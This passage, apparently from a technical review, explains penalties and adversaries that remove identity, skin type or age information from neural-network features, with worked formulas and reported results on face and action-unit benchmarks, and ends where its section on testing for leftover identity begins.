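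The same contrast appeared in a medical task, telling 122 people with HIV from 223 without it by their brain scans. Age was the nuisance because the people with HIV were older on average, and the adversary trained only on the control group. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 71.6% for a plain network, 64.8% with a squared-error adversary and 74.2% with BR-Net. The squared distance correlation between features and age, which is zero only when the two are independent, was 0.21, 0.22 and 0.05 respectively.

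For faces, Adeli and colleagues used the Gender Shades benchmark, which has photographs of members of parliament. The task was to predict sex, and the nuisance was skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. They started from the standard image networks VGG16 and ResNet50, pretrained on everyday photographs, and ran five-fold cross-validation five times. The opportunity gap in the table is the average difference in true positive rate between skin types, in percentage points.

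| Method | VGG16: balanced accuracy | Distance correlation² | Opportunity gap | ResNet50: balanced accuracy | Distance correlation² | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 94.1 | 0.17 | 4.29 | 90.7 | 0.29 | 11.2 |
| Multi-task, also predicts skin type | 94.0 | 0.28 | 4.45 | 94.0 | 0.29 | 4.15 |
| Correlation penalty on the output only | 94.3 | 0.19 | 4.11 | 94.2 | 0.29 | 4.68 |
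| Entropy-based adversary | 95.8 | 0.32 | 4.12 | 91.4 | 0.18 | 3.86 |
| BR-Net | 96.3 | 0.12 | 2.02 | 94.1 | 0.23 | 2.87 |

BR-Net has the smallest opportunity gap with both networks, its strongest result on faces. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. With ResNet50, BR-Net gains 3.4 points over the plain network, but the multi-task model gains 3.3 while learning to recognise skin type. Removing skin type can't explain the multi-task model's gain, and the plain ResNet50 may have trained badly. With VGG16, the entropy-based adversary has the second-highest accuracy, and its features depend most on skin type.

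The benchmark has 1,253 images of 1,253 people, so no person appears in two folds, and the accuracy and the gap measure performance on people the model has not seen. However, Adeli and colleagues measured the distance correlations after training on the entire dataset, using images the model had already seen. The results therefore show fairer predictions for new people, but not that skin type is harder to infer from a new person's features.

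### Splitting features into identity and age

Face recognition reverses the usual roles, since identity is the signal and age the nuisance. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Decorrelated Adversarial Learning for Age-Invariant Face Recognition*, wanted to match photographs of the same person taken many years apart. They split the encoder's 512 features x into two parts. A small network R computes the age part, and the identity part is the remainder:

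x_age = R(x), x_id = x − R(x).

A recognition loss trains x_id to distinguish people, and an age classifier trains x_age to predict one of eight age groups. The photographs had no reliable age labels, so a pretrained model estimated the ages. After training, the system compares faces by x_id alone.

Nothing so far keeps age out of x_id, and a third loss is meant to do that. Two lists of weights reduce each part to a single number, v_id = w_id · x_id and v_age = w_age · x_age, and the correlation between these numbers is

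ρ = Cov(v_id, v_age) / √(Var(v_id) × Var(v_age)).

The canonical correlation of x_id and x_age is the largest |ρ| that any choice of weights can produce. If it is zero, every component of x_id has zero covariance with every component of x_age. The weights act as the adversary, training for 20 iterations to raise |ρ|, and the encoder and R then train for 50 iterations to lower it.

This guarantee is narrower than BR-Net's in two ways. The weights form only linear combinations, so they would miss a relation such as b = f². The penalty also covers only dependence on x_age, so any age information that R fails to put into x_age can stay in x_id unpenalised.

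Wang and colleagues tested the components one at a time. The figures are percentages of faces correctly matched, except for CACD-VS, where the task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person.

| Test | Recognition loss only | With age classifier | With age classifier and decorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FG-NET, first set of a million distractors | 55.86 | 55.84 | 57.92 |
| FG-NET, second set of a million distractors | 58.85 | 58.64 | 60.01 |
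| FG-NET, no distractors | 93.4 | 93.6 | 94.5 |
| MORPH Album 2 | 98.21 | 98.11 | 98.93 |
| CACD-VS | 99.07 | 99.05 | 99.40 |

The age classifier alone does not improve matching, so the gain, which is consistent but small, comes from the decorrelation. FG-NET has 1,002 images of 82 people, so the gain without distractors is about 11 images. On MORPH it is 72 people out of 10,000. None of the training images came from FG-NET or MORPH, so both measure performance on new people. Wang and colleagues did not test how well a classifier could predict age from x_id, so it is unclear whether the method removes age information or only improves matching.

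### Covariance and matching averages

An adversary needs its own training, and the encoder's penalty is only as good as the adversary's current state. The alternative is a formula for dependence that an engineer can calculate on each batch and add to the loss. The simplest is the cross-covariance penalty, which Cheung, Bansal and colleagues (2014), in *Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks*, call XCov. For two lists of numbers y and z, measured on a batch of N images, it is

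C = ½ Σ_i Σ_j [ (1/N) Σ_n (y_i − ȳ_i)(z_j − z̄_j) ]²,

where the bars mark averages over the batch. The square brackets hold the covariance between one number in y and one in z, and the penalty adds up the squares over all pairs.

For example, suppose one feature has the values 3, 3, 1, 1 over four frames, the first two of person A and the last two of person B. The indicator for A is 1, 1, 0, 0, and its covariance with the feature is 0.5. The covariance for B's indicator is −0.5, so the penalty is ½ × (0.5² + (−0.5)²) = 0.25. If the feature's values were 3, 1, 3, 1, both covariances and the penalty would be zero.

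Cheung and colleagues used the XCov penalty on faces to separate expression from everything else. Their network encodes an image as seven expression probabilities and 793 other numbers, then reconstructs the image from both. The penalty keeps expression out of the 793 numbers, which came to encode mostly the person's identity, although training used no identity labels. The network could then change the expression of people absent from training while keeping the face recognisable. Without the penalty, changing the expression probabilities had no effect on the image, because the expression was also spread over the other numbers. Cheung and colleagues showed these results only in generated pictures, and did not measure how much identity remained in the expression probabilities or how much expression remained in the other numbers.

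*Learning Controllable Disentangled Representations with Decorrelation Regularization* (2019) later took the same approach and compared penalties by their effect on generated faces with attributes such as blond hair. A basic autoencoder with XCov easily damaged the person's identity, while a more elaborate model preserved it with either XCov or a penalty based on distance covariance. The choice of penalty seems to have mattered less than the choice of model.

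When the nuisance is a set of identity indicators, the cross-covariance has a simple meaning. If person k supplies a share p_k of the batch, the covariance between a feature and that person's indicator is

p_k × (m_k − m),

where m_k is the feature's average for person k and m its average over the batch. In the example, this is 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 0.5. The penalty is zero exactly when everyone has the same average features, which is also the condition under which a linear AU head can't exploit differences in how often people smile.

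A penalty can match higher moments of a distribution as well as its average. Suppose one person's feature takes the values −1 and 1 equally often and another's is always 0. Both averages are 0, but the variances are 1 and 0, so a penalty that compares variances would detect the difference. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) describes PFRNet, an autoencoder that removes demographic traits from face recognition features, as matching moments across groups in this way.

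Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions at once. It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two values are, for example k(u, v) = exp(−(u − v)²/2). For two groups X and Y,

MMD² = (average k within X) + (average k within Y) − 2 × (average k between X and Y).

For the two people above, this is 0.568 + 1 − 2 × 0.607 = 0.355. With this kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

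### Kernel penalties for any nuisance

MMD needs groups. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) replaces them with a second kernel h on the nuisance, so it also handles age or the angle of the light. Its estimate on a batch of N frames is

HSIC = (1/N²) Σ k_ij h_ij + (1/N⁴) (Σ k_ij)(Σ h_ij) − (2/N³) Σ k_ij h_il,

where k_ij is the similarity of frames i and j in the features and h_ij their similarity in the nuisance. Each sum runs over all the frames its subscripts name. The result is large when frames that are similar in one are also similar in the other. *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning* (2019) proposes this estimate as a training penalty but prints the last term with a plus sign. An engineer who copied that version would get a large penalty even for independent variables.

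For three frames with f = −1, 0, 1 and b = 1, 0, 1, and with the kernel above for both variables, the formula gives 0.527 + 0.522 − 1.035 = 0.014, although the covariance is zero. HSIC has no fixed scale, so 0.014 is not necessarily small. Dividing it by the square root of the product of each variable's HSIC with itself, as a correlation divides by standard deviations, gives 0.26. The result also depends on the kernel's width. If the width is much larger than the differences between frames, all the similarities are near 1 and the penalty detects almost no dependence.

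*CausalAffect* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) applies HSIC to AU detection without identity labels. It computes a separate set of features for each AU from one shared description of the image. One HSIC term lowers the dependence of each AU's features on the shared description, another raises their dependence on the AU's label, and a third lowers the dependence between different AUs. The aim is to discard information that isn't needed to predict the label, which Hu and colleagues expect to include age, gender and identity.

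They tested these penalties on a basic network and on their full model, which also learns how AUs influence one another. The F1 scores come from models trained on six datasets together.

| Model | BP4D | DISFA | GFT | EmotioNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 57.2 | 53.0 | 57.9 | 47.5 |
| Basic network with HSIC penalties | 55.5 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 59.2 |
| Full model without HSIC penalties | 62.8 | 62.9 | 62.6 | 63.4 |
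| Full model with HSIC penalties | 66.7 | 71.5 | 62.4 | 65.0 |

On their own, the penalties lowered the score on BP4D by 1.7 points and helped greatly only on EmotioNet, a collection of internet photographs. In the full model they added 3.9 points on BP4D and 8.6 on DISFA, but nothing on GFT. Since the penalties don't use identity and also separate the AUs from each other, the gains could have several causes. Hu and colleagues don't report whether the AU features still identify people.

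Researchers also use HSIC to separate one expression from another. *Dual Stream Independence Decoupling for True Emotion Recognition under Masked Expressions* (2026) uses one network branch to recognise the emotion a person feels and another to recognise the emotion they pretend to feel, with an HSIC penalty on dependence between the two branches' features.

### Distance correlation

Distance correlation needs no kernel width. It asks whether frames that are far apart in the features are also far apart in the nuisance. The calculation for N frames has four steps:

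1. Compute the distance a_kl between the features of every pair of frames k and l, and the distance b_kl between their nuisance values.
2. From each a_kl, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, then add the average of the whole table. Call the result A_kl, and treat b_kl the same way to get B_kl.
3. Average A_kl × B_kl over all entries. This is the squared distance covariance V²(f, b).
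4. Divide by √(V²(f, f) × V²(b, b)) to get the squared distance correlation, which lies between 0 and 1.

For f = −1, 0, 1 and b = 1, 0, 1, the squared distance covariance is 8/81, or 0.099, and the squared distance correlation is 0.32. The measure is symmetric, so swapping f and b also gives 0.32, whereas BR-Net's adversary detects no dependence in that case.

The true distance correlation between two variables is zero only if they are independent. *Adversarial Dependence Minimization* (2025) gives the definition behind this property. A variable's characteristic function, the average of e^(itx), completely describes its distribution. Distance covariance measures the gap between the joint characteristic function of two variables and the product of their separate ones. This gap is zero only when the joint distribution is the product of the separate distributions, that is, when the variables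 are independent.

Work in several fields brought distance correlation to neural networks. *DisCo Fever* (2020), a particle physics paper, used it as a batch penalty because Pearson correlation misses nonlinear relations and mutual information is hard to calculate from a sample without binning the values. *NoPeek* (2020), a paper on keeping private data out of features that organisations share, emphasises that distance correlation has a closed-form estimate and needs no inner training loop. The number of distances grows with the square of the batch size, so the computation is modest for batches of ordinary size.

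Zhen, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *On the Versatile Uses of Partial Distance Correlation in Deep Learning*, applied distance correlation to faces. Their network generates portraits from a set of labelled attributes, such as age and gender, and a remainder r that holds everything else. An earlier method kept the attributes out of r by keeping r small, but r can be large and still independent of them. Zhen and colleagues replaced that restriction with a penalty on the distance correlation between r and the attributes. They show portraits in which one attribute changes while the pose stays the same, but report no measurements for faces.

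They did measure the penalty's effect on ordinary image recognition. They trained a second network to have features independent of the first network's, then altered images to fool the first network. On a small-image benchmark, the second network classified 59% of the altered images correctly, against 49% without the penalty. The penalty lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 89.1% to 87.6%.

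Partial distance correlation measures the dependence between two variables after accounting for a third. Even features that encode only a smile depend somewhat on identity, and the AU labels could account for that part. Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities*, introduced it by treating the adjusted distance tables as vectors and subtracting from each the part that lies along the table of the third variable. If R stands for the bias-corrected squared distance correlation, the result for features f and identity b, given labels y, is

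R(f, b; y) = (R_fb − R_fy × R_by) / √((1 − R_fy²)(1 − R_by²)).

With R_fb = 0.30, R_fy = 0.60 and R_by = 0.40, this is 0.06/0.73 = 0.08, so the labels account for most of the dependence. A value of zero does not prove conditional independence. Penalties that compare only frames with the same label target it more directly.

### Too few images of each person

These formulas are exact for whole populations, but in training they have to be estimated from one batch at a time. The estimates are worst for identity because it has so many values. A random batch of 50 frames from 27 people has about two frames per person, and on average four of the 27 are missing from it. The indicator of a missing person is 0 in every frame, so its correlation with anything is undefined. Only about 45 of the 1,225 pairs of frames in the batch show the same person twice, and all the evidence about identity comes from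 those pairs.

Matching averages is directly affected by sampling noise. Suppose all 27 people have the same true average features, and each of 2,048 features has a variance of 1 among the frames of one person. The average of two frames then has a squared distance of about 1,024 from the true average by chance alone. The encoder can reduce this chance penalty by making all frames of a person more alike, which suppresses the facial movements the detector needs.

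The usual estimate of distance correlation can reach its maximum even when a batch contains no evidence that the features identify anyone. Suppose a batch has one frame from each of four people, and their feature vectors are all equally far apart. Nobody appears twice, so the batch can't show that the features identify anyone. But the identity indicators of different people are also equally far apart, so the two distance tables are proportional and the squared distance correlation is 1. Real batches are close to this example because vectors with thousands of unrelated numbers tend to lie at similar distances from one another.

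Székely and Rizzo also derived an estimate of the squared distance covariance without this bias. It adjusts each distance a_kl between different frames to

a_kl − (row sum)/(N − 2) − (column sum)/(N − 2) + (sum of all)/((N − 1)(N − 2)),

sets the diagonal to zero, and divides the sum of products by N(N − 3) instead of N². In the four-person example, the distances between indicators are all √2, and each becomes √2 − 3√2/2 − 3√2/2 + 2√2 = 0. The estimated covariance is then zero, as it should be. Zhen and colleagues explain this estimate, but their training penalty for pairs of networks uses the ordinary one, with batches of 128 and 512 images.

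Better sampling also helps. Öztürk and colleagues fill each batch with a fixed number of people and a fixed number of images of each person. A batch of 50 with ten frames from each of five people contains 225 same-person pairs, five times as many as a random batch, but it allows comparisons among only five people. In video, each person's ten frames must also come from different moments.

An adversary avoids part of the problem because its weights build up over thousands of batches, while a formula uses only the current one. Cheung and colleagues suggest using a moving average of the covariance, although they saw no trouble with batches as small as 50. However, their variables were seven expressions rather than dozens of people. Wang and colleagues let the adversary's weights learn across many batches because an exact canonical correlation between two sets of 512 features, calculated on one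 batch of 512 images, would generally be 1 even for unrelated features, as there are enough weights to fit any pattern.

Identity indicators also treat every pair of people as equally different. Zhen and colleagues noticed the same problem with object categories, where indicators put a cat as far from a dog as from an aeroplane, and replaced the indicators with a language model's embeddings of the category names. For faces, the equivalent would be the output of a face recognition network, which places people who look alike close together. Penalising correlation with that output would need no identity labels and could use any face, including faces without AU labels.

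### Formulas and adversaries compared on faces

*DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) compares several of these penalties on two face tasks with strong shortcuts in the training data. On FairFace, the task was to predict a person's labelled sex, and the nuisance was light or dark skin. On YaleB, the task was to predict which way the head was turned, and the nuisance was the direction of the light, given by two angles. Its MMD, kernel and distance-correlation penalties compare images that share a label. The figures are balanced accuracies in percent on test images without the shortcut.

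| Training method | FairFace | YaleB |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 74.4 | 60.7 |
| Adversary | 84.6 | 69.2 |
| MMD | 82.4 | not applicable |
| Kernel penalty related to HSIC | 74.8 | 70.8 |
| Distance correlation | 86.0 | 80.4 |
| No penalty, training data without the shortcut | 90.4 | 97.6 |

Distance correlation performs best on both tasks. The researchers searched a wider range of settings for most rival methods than for their own, so the comparison favours their method less than such tables often do. On FairFace, where the nuisance has two values, distance correlation has a slight lead of 1.4 points over the adversary, and both results vary by about 0.6 between runs. On YaleB, where the nuisance is a pair of continuous angles, the lead is a clear 11 points, with more variation. In both tasks, a batch holds plenty of images for every part of the nuisance's range, which would not be true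 if the nuisance were identity.

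## When the nuisance and the label go together

Most of the penalties covered so far push the encoder towards features that reveal nothing about the person. If people differ in how often they make a movement, this goal conflicts with detecting the movement, because the movement itself is a clue to who is in the picture. A milder goal that avoids the conflict is to let the features reveal as much about the person as the label does, but no more.

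### What full independence costs

Suppose person A smiles in 80 of 100 frames and person B smiles in 20 of 100. If a detector's predictions are independent of the person, it flags the same number of frames for both. If it flags 80 of each, it could be right on every frame of A, but at least 60 of B's flags are false alarms. If it flags 20 of each, it misses at least 60 of A's smiles. In general, if it flags a share q of each person's frames, its error rate is at least |0.8 − q| on A and |q − 0.2| on B. These add up to at least 0.6 for any q, so the average error is at least 0.3, however visible the smiles are.

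Reaching 0.3 also requires the detector to treat the two people differently. If it flags 50 frames of each person, it has to miss 30 of A's smiles and flag 30 of B's frames without one. A detector that uses only the mouth can't do this. If it flags a share s of smiling frames and a share n of the others, it flags 0.8s + 0.2n of A's frames and 0.2s + 0.8n of B's. These are equal only if s = n, which makes its flags unrelated to smiling and its average error 0.5. To make predictions fully independent of the person, an encoder must therefore either discard the smile or use the person's identity to distort it.

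### The general bound

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the result for any two groups. If b_A and b_B are the base rates, ε_A and ε_B the error rates, and the classifier flags the same share of both groups, then

ε_A + ε_B ≥ |b_A − b_B|.

Each wrong prediction moves the number of flagged frames away from the number of true cases by at most one, so in any group the flagged share differs from the base rate by at most the error rate. Both groups have the same flagged share, which is therefore within ε_A of b_A and within ε_B of b_B. The gap between the base rates is then at most ε_A + ε_B, so at least one group has an error rate of at least half the gap. The bound holds for every encoder and head, whatever their size or training.

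If the detector flags different shares of A's and B's frames, the lower bound on the sum of its error rates falls by the difference. Flagging 60% of A's frames and 40% of B's lowers the bound from 0.6 to 0.4, so the minimum error is lower under a weak penalty than under one that makes the shares equal.

The argument extends to a whole training set. Each person's error rate is at least the distance between their base rate and q, so the average error rate is at least the average of those distances. That average is smallest when q is the median base rate. For the training set in which half the people smile in 80% of frames and half in 20%, the smallest average is again 0.3. If base rates were spread evenly between 40% and 60%, it would be only 0.05.

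Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on US census records. The task was to predict whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year, and the nuisance was sex. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much, a gap of 19.7 percentage points.

| Weight of the adversary | Gap in flagged shares | Sum of the two error rates | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.157 |
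| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.278 | 0.159 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.162 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.166 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.201 |

An adversary weight of 5 removed most of the gap and added only 0.020 to the summed error. The bound at that weight is 0.197 − 0.032 = 0.165, and the plain model's summed error already exceeded it. The bound therefore matters most for accurate models. Raising the weight to 50 hardly narrowed the gap further but added another 0.065 to the summed error, so an adversary that is too strong can add more error than the bound requires.

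Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, derived a related limit for features that look the same in a source and a target domain:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_labels − d_features)².

Here d is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two domains, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The limit applies when d_labels is at least as large as d_features. For base rates of 0.8 and 0.2, d_labels is 0.527, so identical features give a lower limit of ½ × 0.527² = 0.14. This is much weaker than the bound of 0.6, which also applies here because identical features lead to the same share being flagged in both domains.

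Matching features can do harm even when the base rates are equal, as an example in the same paper shows. The source data are numbers between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½, and the target data are numbers between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is perfect in both domains. Suppose an encoder adds 1 to the source numbers and subtracts 1 from the target numbers. Both sets then fill the range from 0 to 1, and no domain head can distinguish them, but their labels are now opposite. Any prediction a classifier makes from these features is wrong in one domain, so its two error rates sum to 1. The bound behind domain-adversarial training includes a constant, the lowest summed error any classifier can reach, and the encoder has raised it from 0 to 1.

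These limits apply to the groups whose features the penalty matches, which in AU detection are the training subjects. Fitting them less well would be acceptable if the model then fit new people better. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) includes a proof that full independence cannot improve accuracy when the test data follow the same distribution as the training data. Data from new people do not follow that distribution, so removing identity may still improve accuracy on them. Losing information about smiles in the process would not help, because the model must also detect smiles in new people.

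### Independence within each label

Conditional independence compares only frames with the same label. For features f, label y and person d, the condition is

P(f | y, d) = P(f | y).

A's and B's smiling frames must have the same distribution of features, and so must their frames without a smile. A single feature that is 1 in smiling frames and 0 in the rest satisfies this exactly. It also flags 80 of A's frames and 20 of B's with no errors. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) proved in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* that under this condition the flagged shares can differ by as much as the base rates do, which reduces the lower bound to zero.

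An imperfect detector must have the same hit rate and false-alarm rate for everyone, which fairness researchers call equalised odds. A detector with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate is wrong on 10% of each person's frames, and it flags 74% of A's frames and 26% of B's.

The condition also changes the right target for an identity adversary. If A and B supply equally many frames, someone who knows only whether a frame shows a smile can name the person correctly 80% of the time. That guess has an identity loss of 0.50, compared with ln 2, or 0.69, for random guessing. Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2019), in *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization*, proved that the best possible adversary's loss can be at most 0.50 if the features still determine the label perfectly. If that loss is 0.69, the features have lost the information about the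 smile.

In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) compared full and conditional independence on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. The nuisance was usually sex or race. They widened the gap in base rates by deleting half the positive examples from the group with the lower rate. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The error-rate gap measures how far the groups differ in hit and false-alarm rates.

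| Data | AUROC: no penalty | Full | Conditional | Error-rate gap: no penalty | Full | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch records | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| US income records | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| X-rays, edema | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

On the tabular data, full independence lowered AUROC considerably and widened the error-rate gap in most cases, while conditional independence lowered AUROC by at most 0.03. Conditional independence did not narrow the gap on Communities and Crime, where one group had fewer than 80 rows. On the X-rays, full independence barely lowered AUROC, but it was far from complete, since a probe could still recover the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.62. Parikh and colleagues suspect that many reported benefits of removing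 demographic information come from removing it only partly, which acts as mild regularisation.

Conditional independence also holds when base rates change. If the mix of smiling and neutral frames changes, a model's features for smiling frames stay the same, but the overall distribution shifts. When Parikh and colleagues trained on equal base rates and tested on unequal ones, the gap in flagged shares under full independence rose from 0.02 to 0.19. Under conditional independence, the error-rate gap stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03. In video, a person smiles more during a funny clip than with a hand in cold water, so full independence on one set of tasks may not hold on another.

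### Adding the label to the penalty

The most direct method is to train one adversary per label value. Zhao, Coston and colleagues use two, one for examples with the label and one for those without, and add their penalties. They score each adversary by its balanced error rate, so that a small group counts as much as a large one. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) describes a version that adds another adversary, trained on all the examples after they are reweighted to give every label the same share in each domain. Reweighting removes the original conflict because the base rates no longer differ between domains. For A and B, it would mean counting each of A's neutral frames and each of B's smiling frames four times.

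A single adversary can do the same job if it receives the label as an extra input. It can then guess the person from the label, so the encoder is penalised only for what the features add. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018), the adversary receives the model's prediction and the true label. If it can do no better than with the label alone, the predictions satisfy equalised odds. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018), it receives the features and the label, and the best possible adversary's score is an upper limit on the error-rate gap of any yes-or-no classifier that uses those features. *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (2022) reports that the simple version does not generally guarantee equalised odds for a continuous trait, such as exact age.

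A linear adversary, like the identity head that Ning and colleagues recommend, works poorly in this design because adding the label as an input only shifts its scores by a constant for each label value. If a person's features are higher than everyone else's in smiling frames and lower by the same amount in an equal number of neutral frames, the two differences cancel and the head detects neither. The adversary needs either a hidden layer or separate weights for each label value.

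Akuzawa and colleagues train an ordinary identity head to predict the true person, and train the encoder to make the head's output match each person's share of the training frames with the same label as the input frame. For a smiling frame in the example, the target is 80% for A and 20% for B. This is a maximum-entropy adversary with a target that depends on the label.

They tested it on motion-sensor recordings from 36 people, some of whom avoided jogging and stairs. The first volunteers also missed activities that the researchers added later. On 16 users held out of training, accuracy was 84.0% for a plain network, 83.8% with an ordinary adversary and 84.4% with the matched target. The standard errors are 0.3 to 0.4 points, so these results are indistinguishable. On emotional speech from ten actors, the averages were 62.4%, 60.3% and 64.0%. The ordinary adversary's average was lower than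 the plain network's because of a single actor, for whom accuracy fell from 76.6% to 47.2%. On the other nine, it did slightly better than the plain network.

A third option is to apply the penalty to one class only. An adversary that sees only frames without AU12 pushes the false-alarm rate to be the same for everyone and leaves the hit rate unconstrained. This suits a rare movement such as AU24, since 96% of the frames in BP4D+ lack it. BR-Net's brain-scan experiment likewise trained the adversary on the control group alone. *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (2017) links each choice of training data for the adversary to the kind of fairness it enforces. In its experiments, data balanced across the groups worked much better than a random sample, and surprisingly small sets were enough.

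Batch formulas can use the label too. For each frame i in a batch, Kavak and colleagues give every frame k a weight w_k that is larger the closer its label is to that of frame i, with the weights summing to 1. The squared distance covariance around frame i is then

Σ w_k w_l a_kl b_kl + (Σ w_k w_l a_kl)(Σ w_k w_l b_kl) − 2 Σ_k w_k (Σ_l w_l a_kl)(Σ_l w_l b_kl),

where a_kl and b_kl are pairwise distances as before, with the model's output in place of the features. The penalty divides this by the matching variances and averages over all i. For a yes-or-no label and a narrow weighting, it is simply the distance correlation within each class. A direct calculation stores N³ numbers for a batch of N frames, but Kavak and colleagues found a form that needs only about N². For 256 frames, this reduces 17 million numbers to 66,000. Their penalty acts on the model's output, so the features may still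 contain the nuisance.

### A test on faces

In *Enforcing Conditional Independence for Fair Representation Learning and Causal Image Generation*, Hwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) predicted sex from 1,270 Gender Shades images. They applied a penalty to the features themselves to make them independent of skin type within each sex. The encoder came from a diffusion autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it by gradually removing noise. It produced 512 features and was pretrained on 70,000 other faces.

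The penalty uses two discriminators, networks that learn to tell real examples from artificial ones. To make an artificial example, Hwa and colleagues replace an image's features with those of a random image from the same batch that has the same sex label. The swapped features keep their relation to sex but lose any further relation to skin type. One discriminator receives the features and the sex label, and the other also receives the skin type. If the features carry no information about skin type within each sex, the extra input doesn't help and the two losses are equal. The penalty on the encoder is the squared difference between the two losses.

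Accuracy is in percent and the opportunity gap in percentage points. The ranges are standard deviations over five runs.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Opportunity gap | Distance correlation² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual-information penalty | 88.8 ± 1.3 | 8.4 | 0.022 |
| Multi-task, also predicts skin type | 93.9 ± 0.4 | 7.3 | 0.190 |
| BR-Net | 94.8 ± 0.4 | 5.3 | 0.170 |
| Diffusion autoencoder, no penalty | 93.0 ± 0.6 | 11.5 | 0.326 |
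| Conditional penalty on the output | 94.8 ± 2.1 | 9.9 | 0.120 |
| Conditional penalty on the features | 96.6 ± 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.076 |

The feature penalty has the highest accuracy and the smallest gap. Hwa and colleagues report a McNemar test (χ² = 8.257, p = 0.004), which uses the images that only one of two models gets right to test whether chance could explain the difference between them. But they compared the feature penalty with the diffusion autoencoder without a penalty, not with BR-Net. The lead over BR-Net is 1.8 points, the same as the standard deviation across the new method's runs, and BR-Net's developers had reported 96.3% with a different encoder on nearly the same images.

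The penalty may not account for all of the significant gain, because the penalised models trained the encoder and sex classifier together, while the plain autoencoder got its classifier in a separate step after training. The 94.8% for the output penalty also looks wrong, because that model's accuracies for the six skin types run from 80.5% to 93.7%. The paper does not explain how the faces were divided into training and test sets. The distance correlation is also computed over all images together, whereas the method is meant to produce independence within each sex.

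Hwa and colleagues also ran a synthetic test with four blobs, similar to BR-Net's. A penalty on the features cut the squared distance correlation with the nuisance from 0.432 to 0.055, while a penalty on the output reduced it only to 0.298. An engineer who wants to remove a trait from the features therefore has reason to penalise them directly, even where both penalties give similar accuracy.

### Twelve action units and a few dozen people

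Predicting sex across six skin types gives 12 combinations, so even 1,270 images average about a hundred per combination. AU detection is much harder because twelve AUs that can each be present or absent give 2¹² = 4,096 label combinations. With 27 training subjects, there are 110,592 pairs of person and combination, more than the roughly 93,000 training frames in two thirds of BP4D. Most pairs have no frames, and training one adversary per combination is infeasible.

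Conditioning the shared features on one AU at a time doesn't solve this. Suppose person A often lowers the brow (AU4) while smiling (AU12) and person B never does. If the features have to look the same across everyone's smiling frames, the encoder must hide the lowered brow, which the AU4 head needs. Applying the condition to each AU's output score instead avoids this problem, because the score for AU12 only has to reflect AU12. This takes 24 comparisons, two for each AU, but leaves identity in the shared features. Other compromises are to give an adversary all twelve labels as extra inputs, or to use a distance correlation that gives partial weight to frames with similar label patterns. Both pool evidence across label combinations, so they rely on people differing in similar ways from one combination to the next.

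Rare movements remain a problem. At a base rate of 4%, a BP4D+ subject has about 55 frames with AU24 on average, mostly neighbouring frames from the same video, and a random batch of 50 frames contains about two. Some people may never show it. Kavak and colleagues' overlap condition requires every value of the nuisance to occur with every label. If AU24 appears in only one training subject, no penalty can separate the movement from that person's identity. The adversary for that class has only one subject to predict, so its penalty is zero even if the encoder has simply learned that person's face.

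A yes-or-no label can also miss real differences. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a disease that is more severe in one group, where conditional independence removes severity from the features. Similarly, if A smiles broadly and B faintly, and both count as "AU12 present", the features must not encode how broad the smile is. Conditioning on DISFA's six intensity grades would avoid this but triple the number of classes.

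Equal error rates also prevent the scores from meaning the same thing for everyone. With the 90% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate, a flag is right 97% of the time for A but only 69% for B, because B smiles less often, so no single probability is correct for both.

For a new person, the smile rate is unknown as well. *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representation* (2018) acknowledges that class-by-class matching makes the joint distribution of features and labels the same in a new domain only if the label rates are unchanged. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) gives two counterexamples to the idea that such matching is enough. In one, a classifier meets the condition on every training domain but fails on a new one.

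## Testing whether identity is still in the features

Each penalty has its own measure of success, such as the adversary's loss or the distance correlation in a batch. The encoder is trained to improve that measure, which can happen while the features still identify people. Checking whether identity remains therefore requires a separate test after training.

### Why a failing adversary proves little

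An adversary can fail to predict identity because the features no longer contain that information, but also because the adversary is too small, has had too few updates or lags behind a changing encoder.

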